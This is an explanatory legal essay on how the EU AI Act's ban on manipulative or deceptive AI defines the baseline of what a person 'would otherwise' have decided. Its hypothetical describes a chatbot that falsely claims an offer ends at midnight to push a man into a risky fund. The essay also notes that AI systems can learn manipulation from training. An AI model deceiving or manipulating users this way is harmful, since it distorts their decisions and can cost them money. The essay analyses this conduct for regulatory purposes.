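Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act contains a legal test that resembles this comparison. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour or are meant to. The ban applies only if the technique substantially impairs people's ability to make an informed choice, "thereby causing them to take a decision" they would not otherwise have taken, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* add that there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

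The guidelines don't define "otherwise", but they describe the comparison in two ways. The passage on manipulative techniques refers to decisions that people would not normally have made "if they were not subjected to the manipulative techniques", so the baseline is the same system without the technique. The passage on deceptive techniques refers to behaviour that would not have happened without the interaction with the AI system, or without the deceptive content. Without the interaction, the person has no conversation, which is closer to a no-action or absent-system baseline.

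The two baselines can lead to opposite results. Suppose a chatbot persuades a man to put his savings into a risky fund. Most of its arguments are accurate, but it also tells him falsely that the offer ends at midnight. If the accurate arguments alone would have persuaded him, he would have made the same decision without the false deadline, but he would have kept his money in the bank if the conversation had never happened.

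A baseline that removes only the technique fits the article better. The word "thereby" ties the decision to the impairment, and the impairment must come from the technique. The European Commission also treats lawful persuasion as outside the prohibition. If regulators compared the chatbot with no conversation, they would also count the effects of its accurate arguments against it.

This reading also addresses one weakness of the starting-preference baseline. According to the guidelines, the link to harm does not cover changes from external factors that a provider can neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as when someone becomes depressed because of events in his personal life. If we compared him with his state on the first day, we would attribute the depression to the system. We avoid this error if we compare the system with the same system minus the technique, because those events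 would have happened either way.

Regulators can apply the test without running an experiment. The European Commission borrows from consumer law, under which a practice need only be likely to affect an average consumer's decisions. Authorities judge for themselves how such a person would typically react, and don't have to show that a given percentage of people changed their minds. Under the AI Act, they would consider an average member of the group the system affects, or a specific individual if the manipulation is personalised.

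An authority can therefore act before anyone has suffered harm. But its baseline is then a judgement about how people normally decide, and two authorities could judge differently. Evidence from a company's own randomised tests would make the comparison more reliable, and under the guidelines, authorities should consider scientific methods and information about a system's real effects.

The prohibition also applies if nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. But if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate precautions, the system doesn't count as using purposefully manipulative techniques.

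The test is too narrow to be a general measure of influence on preferences. It concerns decisions, and a person's interests can change for years without leading to an identifiable decision. The guidelines do mention effects on how people form opinions, as well as psychological harm that builds up over time, such as emotional dependence on a companion app. But the feed in the example uses no suspect technique and causes no significant harm, so it would easily pass whether it raised or lowered the user's interest in politics.

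The legal test settles who sets the reference better than the other approaches do, because legislators chose it and neither the company nor the person under its influence can change it. But legislators left much of its content open. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, and authoritative interpretation is up to the Court of Justice of the EU. Many national authorities share responsibility for enforcement. A year after the prohibitions took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that none of these authorities had announced any action. So no regulator had yet had to explain, in a decided case, what a person would otherwise have done.
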